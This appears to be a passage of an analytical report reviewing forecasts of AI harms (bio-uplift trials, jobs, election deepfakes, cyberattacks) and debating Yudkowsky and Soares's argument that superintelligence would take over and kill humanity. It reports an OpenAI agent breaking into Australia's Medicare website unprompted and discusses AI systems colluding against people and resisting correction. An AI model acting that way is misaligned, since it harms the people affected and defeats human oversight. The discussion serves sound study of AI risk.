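Every group expected too many successes. If the true success rate with AI were 27%, a result as low as four out of 77 would occur about once in a million trials. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would occur about once in 280 trials. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the result, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

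The trial is much weaker evidence about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. There were only nine successes, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecast ratio of 2.3. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore doesn't show that AI was no help.

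Other measures do suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they finished one of the tasks about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is closer to the virologists' ratio than to the superforecasters', so which group forecast best depends on whether forecasts are judged on the level or the ratio.

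Participants who had AI thought it less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

The institute then showed the forecasters the result and asked again about the outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how surprising the result was, but reasonable because the trial tested only one step toward an outbreak. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%. They therefore thought a fivefold uplift would only about double the risk.

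In an account published by METR (2026), one of the people who ran the trial notes that it tested a single threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work. The trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help a team of experts, who would be harder to recruit and whose success would be harder to define. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did not ask participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker's job would be harder in these respects, but the attacker would also have more than eight weeks.

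### Later models

The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, suggests that the age of the models matters a good deal. It draws on the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI.

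By the new count, 29 people in the AI group used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt at one task. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%. The original analysis had put that rate at 21%, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. It divided the 12 successes by all 56 people recorded as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those.

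The 29 may have been more capable or more careful than the others, so better advice might not have brought everyone up to 41%. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. They expect a new trial could show more uplift.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. Most of the other evidence concerns plans and instructions on paper:

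- The UK's AI Security Institute found that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.
- For Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon had experts grade non-experts' attack plans without knowing who had used AI. AI made a confirmed, material difference only to radiological plans, and not to chemical, biological or nuclear ones.
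- The company Reflection compared its Beam model with an existing one, Kimi K3, in a small trial of written plans. The difference was not statistically significant, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

These results are compatible with Active Site's. A person can write a feasible plan and still be unable to carry it out, and Reflection's comparison measures only what a new model adds to an older one's help. Trained scientists seem to have the same difficulty. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

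After seeing the 2025 result, the institute's forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Neither forecast has been tested yet. Both look low to anyone who gives weight to the reanalysis, and the forecasters may have overcorrected for the error in their first forecast.

### Entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 the news site Axios reported, from an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, his forecast that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% "in the next one to five years". The latest deadline is May 2030, so the forecast is still open.

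The forecast is also hard to score. "Could" doesn't specify a probability, and "wipe out" might mean that half of today's junior jobs disappear or that half as many young people have junior jobs. These outcomes would differ if companies created new junior jobs while cutting old ones.

Studies from 2026 have found signs of weaker employment among young workers, but nothing close to a loss of half their jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap between groups does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs have disappeared. For example, if the number of young people in exposed jobs fell from 100 to 97 while the number in other jobs grew from 100 to 120, the gap would be 19%, but only three jobs would have disappeared.

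The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, without any discernible fall in the number employed. The early stages of Amodei's forecast might look like this, because employers can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone. But an ordinary slowdown that happened to hit the same occupations could also have caused it. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had fallen even in jobs with little exposure to AI, which gives that explanation some support.

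Employers have had access to capable AI for several years. It is uncertain whether they will reorganise work around it, whether it will do whole jobs or only some of the tasks, and whether cheaper work will create more demand. Amodei knows a great deal about AI, but that gives him no special insight into these questions. He could still be right about all of them, since his forecast has more than three years left to run.

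The unemployment forecast has a clear measure, the official US rate, which was a little over 4% when he spoke. But a rate of 10% would not prove that AI was responsible. US unemployment has reached 10% in three downturns since the Second World War, in 1982, 2009 and 2020, and AI caused none of them. At that frequency, any five-year period has about a 17% chance of including such a downturn.

### Elections

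The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It warned that its spread "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments". Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in late 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" in the coming US election, though he added that he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong.

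Researchers who counted cases after the 2024 elections did not find the surge of AI misinformation that had been forecast. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases that the magazine *Wired* had collected from elections around the world. It found no intent to deceive in half of them. Some politicians, for instance, had used AI to translate their own speeches. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

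*Wired* could count only the fakes that somebody noticed, and Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure. The counts are still good evidence against a flood of fakes, because a flood would be hard to miss. They are weaker evidence about the Forum's warning, which was about legitimacy, because they don't measure whether voters trust a government less. If trust did fall, AI would be only one of many causes.

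AI content was much more common in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a Poynter count that Nieman Lab published that month. That implies a 2024 total of at most about $60,000, so part of the increase may reflect better counting. *Fortune* reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it.

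It is partly fair to say that someone who forecast the flood for 2024 was only two years early. But the warnings had mostly concerned anonymous fakes and foreign governments, whereas the largest measured use came from the campaigns themselves. The amount spent on the advertisements is also a poor proxy for damage, because they ranged from harmless substitutes for stock footage to an invented monologue attributed to a Senate candidate in Texas. To show that the advertisements did damage, researchers would need evidence that they misled voters or changed votes.

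### Cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes unusually careful forecasts. It gives dates and uses probability terms that the British government has defined, such as "almost certainly" (about 95% or more) and "unlikely" (roughly 25% to 35%).

In January 2024, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, it forecast that AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" over the next two years. The deadline passed in January 2026. Whether attacks increased depends on the measure:

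| British measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents the NCSC handled, year to August 2024 and 2025 | 430 | 429 |
| Of these, "nationally significant" | 89 | 204 |
| Businesses reporting a breach or attack, government surveys of 2024 and 2025 | 50% | 43% |

The impact of attacks seems to have grown, but the evidence on volume is mixed. In the US, losses reported to the FBI also rose, but they had been rising for years, so a forecaster who ignored AI would have predicted that too. But the NCSC claimed that AI would make attacks worse than they would otherwise have been, which none of these measures can test. The claim was probably right, because criminals were already using AI to write convincing messages, but this record gives little reason to credit the agency with special foresight.

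Its second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), made the bolder forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely before 2027" and that skilled people would still need to be involved. Six months later, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. People had chosen the targets and approved the important steps, and only a few of the attacks succeeded.

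The NCSC's forecast was strictly correct, because people remained involved in advanced attacks. But it looked much less secure than it had in May. By the end of 2026, AI systems were breaking into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network on their own. An OpenAI agent also got into Australia's Medicare website without anyone telling it to, although hardly anyone would call that attack advanced. The NCSC now describes a step change in what AI can do for attackers.

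The forecast runs until 31 December 2026. If a fully automated attack is discovered before then, it will count only moderately against the agency, because the agency gave such an attack about a 30% chance. An attack may also be discovered late, as happened with Medicare.

According to the same assessment, there was a "realistic possibility" (40% to 50%) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. This forecast has a date and a defined probability, but it is almost impossible to score because nobody has a measure of how vulnerable critical systems are, and defences have not stayed the same.

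### Which way forecasts of harm err

The forecasts that events have settled tended to overestimate AI's effects but not its capabilities. People expected too much uplift in the Active Site trial and too many election deepfakes in 2024, while the same kind of people expected AI to master the virology test years later than it did. A natural explanation is that they concentrated on the capability and paid too little attention to the other steps between capability and harm. An election deepfake, for instance, has to reach voters, persuade them and have an effect that an ordinary lie would not have had.

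This sample is small, though, and part of the pattern probably arises because forecasts with early deadlines are settled first. If damage lags behind capability by several years, forecasts for 2024 and 2025 will look alarmist even if those for 2028 and 2030 turn out to be too low. Amodei's forecast and the epidemic forecasts, which concern much greater harm than the others, are still open.

Alarming forecasts also get more publicity, which makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they are. Suppose that ten harms each have a 10% chance of happening, and that forecasters give five of them a 5% chance and the other five a 15% chance. These forecasts are right on average, but if newspapers report only the 15% figures, forecasters will seem to have exaggerated the risk by half. Forecasters can also look too pessimistic when their warnings lead people to prevent the harm.

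Either side can cite older forecasts as support. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. No attack of the kind most people would picture took place. But in 2007 insurgents in Iraq blew up lorries carrying chlorine, and a question that counted chemical attacks in a war would have resolved Yes.

Someone who starts from disasters and looks back for forecasts of them will usually conclude the opposite, that forecasters are complacent. Few people can have given a high probability to a $6 billion theft from Binance in 2026. Forecasters' scores also leave out harms that nobody thought to ask about. None of the forecasts in this section mentions teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, though families have been suing AI companies over such deaths since 2024.

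To test whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate harm, researchers would have to choose the questions before the answers are known, include dull questions as well as frightening ones, and score every forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to doing this. Its forecasts of cybercrime losses in 2026 will be among the first forecasts of damage itself that can be checked, when the FBI publishes its total in 2027.

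## The argument that outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them

Forecasters have often been wrong about AI's progress and the damage it does, even a year or two ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares think the long-run outcome is easier to predict. They distinguish an "easy call", which someone can make confidently without knowing the details, from a "hard call", which depends on details that nobody knows. They consider the arrival date of superintelligence a hard call, but they think it is an easy call that the result will be human extinction. Yudkowsky has said in an interview that the endpoint of a process is easier to predict than the path, meaning the sequence and timing of the events that lead to it.

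In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Quirk quotes two examples from the book's introduction. Nobody knows how a person will choose their lottery numbers or which numbers will be drawn, but the person will almost certainly not win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it falls into hot water, but the cube will melt. Rob Bensinger, who has worked with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a Moon probe to explain their view. Physics makes it easier to foresee that people will one day send a probe to the Moon than to foresee when, or what rockets will be able to do in five years. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that relates a rocket's fuel to its final speed in 1903, and a probe first hit the Moon in 1959. Someone who understood the equation could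 have known that the trip was possible without knowing that it was 56 years away.

Yudkowsky thinks few outcomes are easy to predict. In *disjunctions antipredictions etc*, from 2008, he wrote that he tries to ask whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited, rather than what will happen. Some propositions seemed unavoidable to him, but he thought these should be rare because the future is hard to predict. Each claim that an outcome is easy to predict therefore needs its own justification.

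Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed a dozen examples. Some are about the past. Someone in 1975 could have known that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and someone in 2006 could have known that a superintelligence would be able to predict how certain proteins fold. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did so in 2020, though it was nowhere near superintelligent. One call failed. In 1972, almost anyone would have predicted that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, would die when her plane broke up in the air, but she survived. The list is not a track record, because Yudkowsky and Soares already knew how the past examples had turned out when they chose them.

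### Szilard's letter

The 1939 warning about nuclear weapons is their main historical example of an undated forecast. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Szilard and Albert Einstein began work on the letter on 30 July 1939. Einstein signed it, and it went to President Roosevelt.

In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) was more confident about the next step than about the final outcome. He called it "almost certain" that scientists could achieve a nuclear chain reaction in a large mass of uranium "in the immediate future". He called it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, and he gave no date for them. His confidence about the chain reaction came from experiments that Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot had done in the previous four months. Fermi's team produced the chain reaction in December 1942,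 and the first bomb test followed in July 1945.

Einstein was also wrong about a detail of the path. He thought a bomb carried by boat could destroy a whole port, but that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. Six years later, American aircraft dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

Waiting for Szilard and Einstein to supply a date and a method of delivery before heeding their letter would have meant ignoring a sound warning. To that extent, the example supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But it doesn't show that the outcome was easier to foresee than the path, because Szilard and Einstein were more certain of what would happen soon than of what it would lead to.

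### What makes an endpoint predictable

Endpoints can be predictable for several reasons, and each reason requires a different kind of knowledge.

| Example | What is hard to predict | What makes the endpoint predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive atom | When it decays | A steady, known chance of decay |
| Chemical reaction or melting ice | The motion of each molecule | Physics determines the equilibrium |
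| Climate | The weather on a given day | Fluctuations cancel out in an average |
| Lottery ticket | The winning numbers | Nearly all of the equally likely draws lose |
| Chess engine | Its moves | Its goal is known, and it is much better than its opponent |
| Moon probe | The date and the design | Physics allows it, and people keep trying |

Nobody can predict exactly when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists can be this confident because they have measured the half-life using enormous numbers of identical atoms.

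Chemists can often calculate which substances a reaction will leave behind, even when the intermediate stages are too brief to observe. They still need to know whether the reaction will reach equilibrium in a reasonable time. Graphite, for example, is more stable than diamond at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but diamonds last for billions of years.

Climate is an average over weather, and averages are easier to predict than single days. If the temperature on a given day is typically 5°C away from the average for the time of year, the average of 900 unrelated days will typically be off by only 5/√900, or about 0.17°C. Averaging helps only when there are many events. If the first superintelligence can kill everyone, humanity gets one result, which is more like a single day's weather.

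A chess engine's victory is predictable because the engine keeps pursuing the same goal whatever its opponent does. Yudkowsky and Soares use the program Stockfish to illustrate this in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could not predict Stockfish's moves without being at least as good at chess as it is, but they could easily predict that it would beat them.

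They acknowledge that this may look paradoxical, because the result of a game follows exactly from the moves. They explain that the rules have many consequences that a weaker player cannot see. When Stockfish makes a surprising move, the observer should conclude that they have missed something and keep expecting it to win. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points, whatever openings the two choose.

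Bostrom (2009) gives an older version of the same idea in *The Future of Humanity*. It may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will be at her destination after five hours. This depends on knowing her destination. Otherwise, her position after five hours is harder to guess than after one, because she could have gone farther.

The Moon probe is predictable because physics allows it and people want it. Powered flight was similar, since birds had already shown that something heavier than air could fly. But knowing this didn't help people predict when it would happen. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts that the New York Times suggested in 1903 that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years, about two months before the Wright brothers flew.

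### How a small yearly risk adds up

People who warn of nuclear war have long used a version of the argument about the atom. If an event has a constant hazard rate h, the chance that it has happened by time t is

1 − e^(−ht)

This approaches 100% as t grows, however small h is. In *Rethinking National Security*, Hellman supposes that the risk of a third world war is only one in 500 each year, and puts the total risk over the 80-year life of a child born today at close to one in six. The formula gives 1 − e^(−0.16), or 14.8%, which is nearer to one in seven, but he is still right that a risk that looks negligible in any one year can be large over a lifetime.

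The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow made a much bolder forecast in 1960. He reasoned in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* that a dozen or more states could acquire nuclear weapons within perhaps six years. If enough states made enough of them, he wrote, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness, which he said had "the certainty of statistical truth". According to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, he concluded that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty".

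There has been no nuclear war in the 66 years since. To be 99% sure of a war within ten years, Snow would have had to assume about a 37% chance of war in each year of peace. If the chance were 1% a year, there would be a 52% chance of getting through 66 years without a war. The record therefore refutes Snow's deadline but is hardly evidence against a risk of 1% a year. Snow was right that risks accumulate, but he had no good estimate of the annual risk.

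The Strategist describes a common illustration in which a person who flips a coin ten times has a 99.9% chance of at least one head. The chance of heads is the same on every flip, but the risk of nuclear war can change because people respond to it. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their capitals, and most states later agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nine states have them today, fewer than the dozen or more that Snow thought could soon build them.

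### Two ways the certainty can fail

Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning one that a process never leaves once it has entered it. If extinction is the only absorbing state, and the hazard rate is constant and above zero, extinction is certain to happen eventually.

But there may be another absorbing state. Suppose that civilisation has a 1% hazard rate of extinction each year and a 3% hazard rate of reaching a condition in which it is permanently safe. The chance of extinction by year t is then

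1/(1 + 3) × (1 − e^(−0.04t))

This never rises above 25%. Civilisation is certain to reach one of the two states eventually, but it has a 75% chance of reaching safety first.

The hazard rate may also fall. Suppose it starts at 2% a year and halves every ten years. Its total over all future time is 0.02 × 10/ln 2, or about 0.29, so the chance that the disaster ever happens is 1 − e^(−0.29), again about 25%.

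| Chance that the disaster has happened after | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% a year, with a 3% chance a year of permanent safety | 8% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 2% a year, halving every ten years | 13% | 24% | 25% | 25% |

The three rows are very similar for the first ten years, so it would be hard to tell from early experience which of them describes the world.

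Bostrom considers a civilisation that repeatedly collapses and recovers. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in a breakthrough to a far more advanced condition, one or the other is certain to happen eventually, unless the chance falls to zero fast enough. A chance that halves every ten years falls fast enough. A risk of 2% in the first year, 1% in the second, 0.67% in the third and so on (2% divided by the number of the year) falls too slowly, so the disaster is certain in the end. That certainty is of no practical concern, however, because the total risk would take about 600 trillion years to reach 50%, which is more than 40,000 times the age of the universe.

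Bostrom also gives reasons why the risk to humanity might fall. People may spread to other planets. They may also survive the invention of superintelligence, which could itself cause extinction, and then use it to avoid other dangers. If dangerous technologies were going to destroy civilisation, they might do so within the few centuries in which people invent them, and the risk would be lower after that.

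The example with two absorbing states shows the limits of the endpoint argument. When the process ends depends on the sum of the two rates, and which outcome it reaches depends on their ratio. If both rates doubled, the process would end twice as soon on average, but the chance of extinction would still be 25%. When the rates are constant, the date and the outcome are statistically independent, so learning one doesn't help predict the other.

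Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that a person can know the outcome without knowing the date, and critics are mistaken to infer from their silence about dates that they can't know the outcome. But the same mathematics applies to someone who expects AI to turn out well and can't say when. Not knowing the date is compatible with any outcome, so people need evidence about the ratio to choose between outcomes.

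Radioactive atoms show why the ratio matters. Potassium-40 decays into calcium about 89% of the time and into argon about 11% of the time, and these proportions can't be calculated from its half-life. Bismuth-212 also decays in two ways, but both lead within minutes to the same stable form of lead. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nearly every way of building superintelligence likewise leads to the same result, but they have to defend that claim with facts about AI.

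### The argument about superintelligence

Their case has four main premises. The examples support some of them much better than others.

| Premise | Example that supports it | What the example leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build superintelligence unless people stop it | Moon probe, powered flight, nuclear weapons | Whether people will stop it |
| It will steer the world effectively | Chess engine | Whether skill is enough to overcome humanity's advantages |
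| Its destination will differ from what people want | Lottery ticket | Whether training selects goals as blindly as a lottery draws numbers |
| That destination leaves no room for humans | None | Nearly everything |

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) identifies three reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for thinking that someone will build superintelligence: some AI companies are openly trying to build it and expect to profit from it, they could use AI to speed up their research, and no law of physics prevents it.

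Bostrom proposes a more general principle, the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development continues, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He admits that this could be false, for instance if a technology is possible in principle but too difficult ever to develop. He also writes that people may be able to foresee which capabilities humanity will eventually have, but that it is often hard to predict what they will do with them. The conjecture therefore supports only this premise.

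People have so far refrained from some things that seem feasible. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Thirty years of restraint do not refute a claim about what will happen eventually, and Bostrom thinks a permanent halt to technology would be very hard, because it would have to cover every country and every underground group for tens of thousands of years.

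A halt may not need to last that long, though. Suppose that each year a worldwide ban on superintelligence has a 1% chance of collapsing, and researchers have a 3% chance of learning how to control a superintelligence. If disaster always follows when the ban collapses first, the chance of disaster is 25%, as in the earlier example. Yudkowsky and Soares want such a ban, so they too think extinction is avoidable, provided that nobody builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding.

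**It will steer effectively.** In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen result. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that understanding and acting are different capacities. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their premise by defining intelligence to include both.

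Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by pointing out that good prediction takes planning, because a scientist who wants to predict the physical world has to design experiments, obtain equipment and change course when something goes wrong. A very good predictor would therefore have to be able to pursue goals, but those goals could be as modest as finishing an experiment. Companies are already building AI agents to pursue goals because such agents are useful, which is a stronger reason to accept the premise and does not depend on any definition.

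Kraus doubts that steering well would be enough to defeat humanity, because intelligence is not the same as power and people could make a takeover harder by securing laboratories, guarding the models and using other AI systems to watch for signs of malice. In chess, Stockfish beats everyone from the normal starting position, but a grandmaster would usually beat it if it began without its queen. Humanity also starts with an advantage, since it controls the factories, power stations and armies, but the chess example can't show how large that advantage is. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be worth little against technology that nobody had imagined, and they compare humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

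**The AI will pursue outcomes that differ from what people want.** Yudkowsky and Soares argue that as minds improve, their predictions tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, but their goals have no such tendency. Two equally skilled generals, for example, may want opposite outcomes in a war. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which they summarise roughly as saying that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which ranks the outcomes and measures how strongly it prefers each. Evidence can show that its probabilities are wrong, but the theorem doesn't limit what it may want.

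This is a good argument against the hope that an AI will become kind simply by becoming intelligent. But it also implies that the outcome is harder to predict. Observers know Stockfish's goal because its programmers built it to win at chess. If a superintelligence could have almost any goal, observers can infer from its skill that it will achieve its goal, but not what that goal is.

To conclude that an AI's unknown goal will be a bad one, Yudkowsky and Soares need to claim that people would like very few of the goals it might end up with. A lottery ticket almost certainly loses because the machine is equally likely to draw any of the many possible combinations, but developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. They train it, test it and train it again, so its goals depend on how strongly this process favours acceptable ones.

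Suppose, for illustration, that one possible goal in a million is acceptable. If training made each acceptable goal 100,000 times as likely as each unacceptable one, the AI's chance of getting an acceptable goal would be about 9%. If training made each acceptable goal ten million times as likely, the chance would be about 91%. We cannot tell which of these cases is more realistic just by counting possible goals.

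Such strong selection does happen in AI. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but trained language models nearly always write grammatical sentences. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that models learn grammar by predicting text, and developers can score each prediction against real text. They say that nobody has a simple score for whether an AI is steering toward what people want, at least not one that an AI couldn't exploit. Yudkowsky also argues that ignorance rarely helps, just as engineers who understand rockets poorly don't accidentally make one fly twice as far on half the fuel.

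Their main evidence that training can miss its target comes from evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that survived and reproduced, but it produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, devise clever tests and make changes, as AI developers can. This difference is substantial but helps only if the tests reveal what an AI would do once it was powerful enough to resist correction. Researchers disagree about whether they would, and examples from physics or chess don't help answer that question.

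Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI with strange goals would not leave people alive, because almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials. In their fictional story, as Kraus summarises it, the AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

One reason for doubt is that the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could use the rest might lose very little by sparing the planet. But it would have a reason to do so only if it cared about people at least slightly or gained something from keeping them.

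Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who considers his views similar to the institute's but less extreme, has put the chance of literal extinction below 50%. He thinks AI will probably take over but may leave humanity a very small share of the universe, partly because it may care a little about humans and partly for strategic reasons. He still thinks something comparably bad to extinction is more likely than not. People who accept most of the institute's argument can therefore disagree about the outcome.

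Quirk's verdict on the book follows the same division. Quirk accepts that artificial minds will eventually exceed human ones and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would choose to do so, or that it would refuse to serve its creators. Quirk also complains that the comparison with melting ice makes the prediction sound as certain as a natural law.

Very high confidence in the conclusion requires even higher confidence in each premise. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that the journalist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. To reach that figure from these four premises alone, someone would have to be about 99.87% sure of each, given the ones before it (0.9987⁴ ≈ 0.995). Someone who was 95% sure of each would get about 81%. The total could be higher if AI might also kill everyone in some other way, and Soares reportedly thinks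 that his case rests on several separate routes to disaster, but each route would need its own evidence.

### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at Epoch AI, is one of the most direct critics of the endpoint argument. He agrees that superintelligence is possible, that people should be careful with it, and that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict than the steps in between. But he thinks Yudkowsky has given no good reason to treat AI as one of those cases. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 10–20%.

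He objects to the comparison with chemistry because chemists have strong theoretical and experimental grounds for expecting a reaction to settle into a particular equilibrium, and he knows of no comparable grounds for expecting the world to settle into a particular state after the invention of advanced AI, regardless of how people develop it. Even if such a state existed, someone would still have to show that it contains no humans.

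A defender could reply that the laws of physics and the usefulness of resources take the place of chemistry, because whatever happens along the way, the most capable agents will eventually decide how to use most of the matter within their reach. This makes it plausible that the far future will look very different from the present. But it doesn't show who those agents will be or what goals they will have, so it leaves Barnett's question open.

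Barnett also thinks the comparison with Stockfish relies on several unstated assumptions. Chess has two players, and one can win only if the other loses. He asks why all of humanity should count as one player and all AI systems as the other, and why their interests should be completely opposed. He also asks whether the AI would want to win at all, and what winning means, since an AI could acquire more resources than humanity without killing anyone.

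Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the last of these questions without assuming a war. They claim only that a capable AI achieves whatever goal it pursues, and that people could die as a side effect, much as animals die when builders clear a forest. On the number of players, Kraus reports that they think humans would not know how to steer any of the AI systems well enough to keep them on humanity's side, and that the systems could cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

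Many AI systems with different goals might conspire against people, but whether they would is much harder to predict than the result of a chess match. A large difference in skill is enough to predict who will win at chess, while a prediction about many AI systems also depends on who would side with whom. Some might find it useful to trade with people or to support them against a rival. Kraus notes that there could be billions of highly capable AI agents by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that their alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent most of them from conspiring.

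Barnett's third objection is to an analogy with climate. Defenders of the endpoint argument point out that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 although nobody can predict the weather two months ahead. Barnett replies that this compares an average with a single day. The proper comparison is between the climate of 2100 and the climate of 2040, and 2100 is no easier to predict.

If scientists know only the range of possible warming per decade, their forecasts become less precise the further ahead they predict. Suppose they know that the world will warm by between 0.15°C and 0.45°C each decade. After two decades the range is 0.3°C to 0.9°C, which is 0.6°C wide. After eight decades it is 1.2°C to 3.6°C, which is four times as wide. Actual forecasts for 2100 are also broad. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 estimates, which Bostrom quotes, ranged from 1.1°C to 6.4°C of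 warming by the end of the century, depending on emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them. To narrow that range, scientists would have to know part of the path, namely how much carbon dioxide people will emit in the decades between.

Some features of the climate could nevertheless be easier to predict for 2100 than for 2040. If a scientist was 95% sure that an ocean current would collapse permanently by 2095, but only 40% sure that it would do so by 2040, they could predict its state in 2100 much more confidently than its state in 2040. This example is like that of the radioactive atom, and it works because the scientist already has evidence that the current is heading for collapse and will not recover. Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about whether anyone has similar evidence about AI, so the example cannot settle their disagreement.

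Barnett expects a gradual transition, in which people hand over control to AI systems much as parents hand over to their children. If so, the values of those systems may depend on many choices along the way, and a forecaster could not predict the endpoint without knowing something about the path. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between AI systems that people can safely study and the first one that could kill everyone. Such a break would make many earlier steps irrelevant. Kraus observes that they do not make clear why they expect this break, and he thinks it is far from certain.

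He also criticises their fictional story for assuming that the rest of the world does not adapt as AI advances. The story's AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by the time it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no government has meaningful rules. In reality, AI companies already test their models for dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic withheld one of its models from general release in April 2026.

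Yudkowsky and Soares never offered the story as a forecast, and Quirk warns readers not to mistake it for the book's main argument. The difference matters only if testing and delays like these change the odds of the final outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares think the odds would barely change because, in their view, methods that work on weaker systems would fail on the first one powerful enough to kill everyone.

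## Whether a theory of eventual catastrophe must make near-term predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares believe that safety methods that work on today's AI systems would fail on the first superintelligence. If so, today's systems may provide little evidence about whether their theory is true. This is one of the main objections that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", because nothing people could observe in time would count against it.

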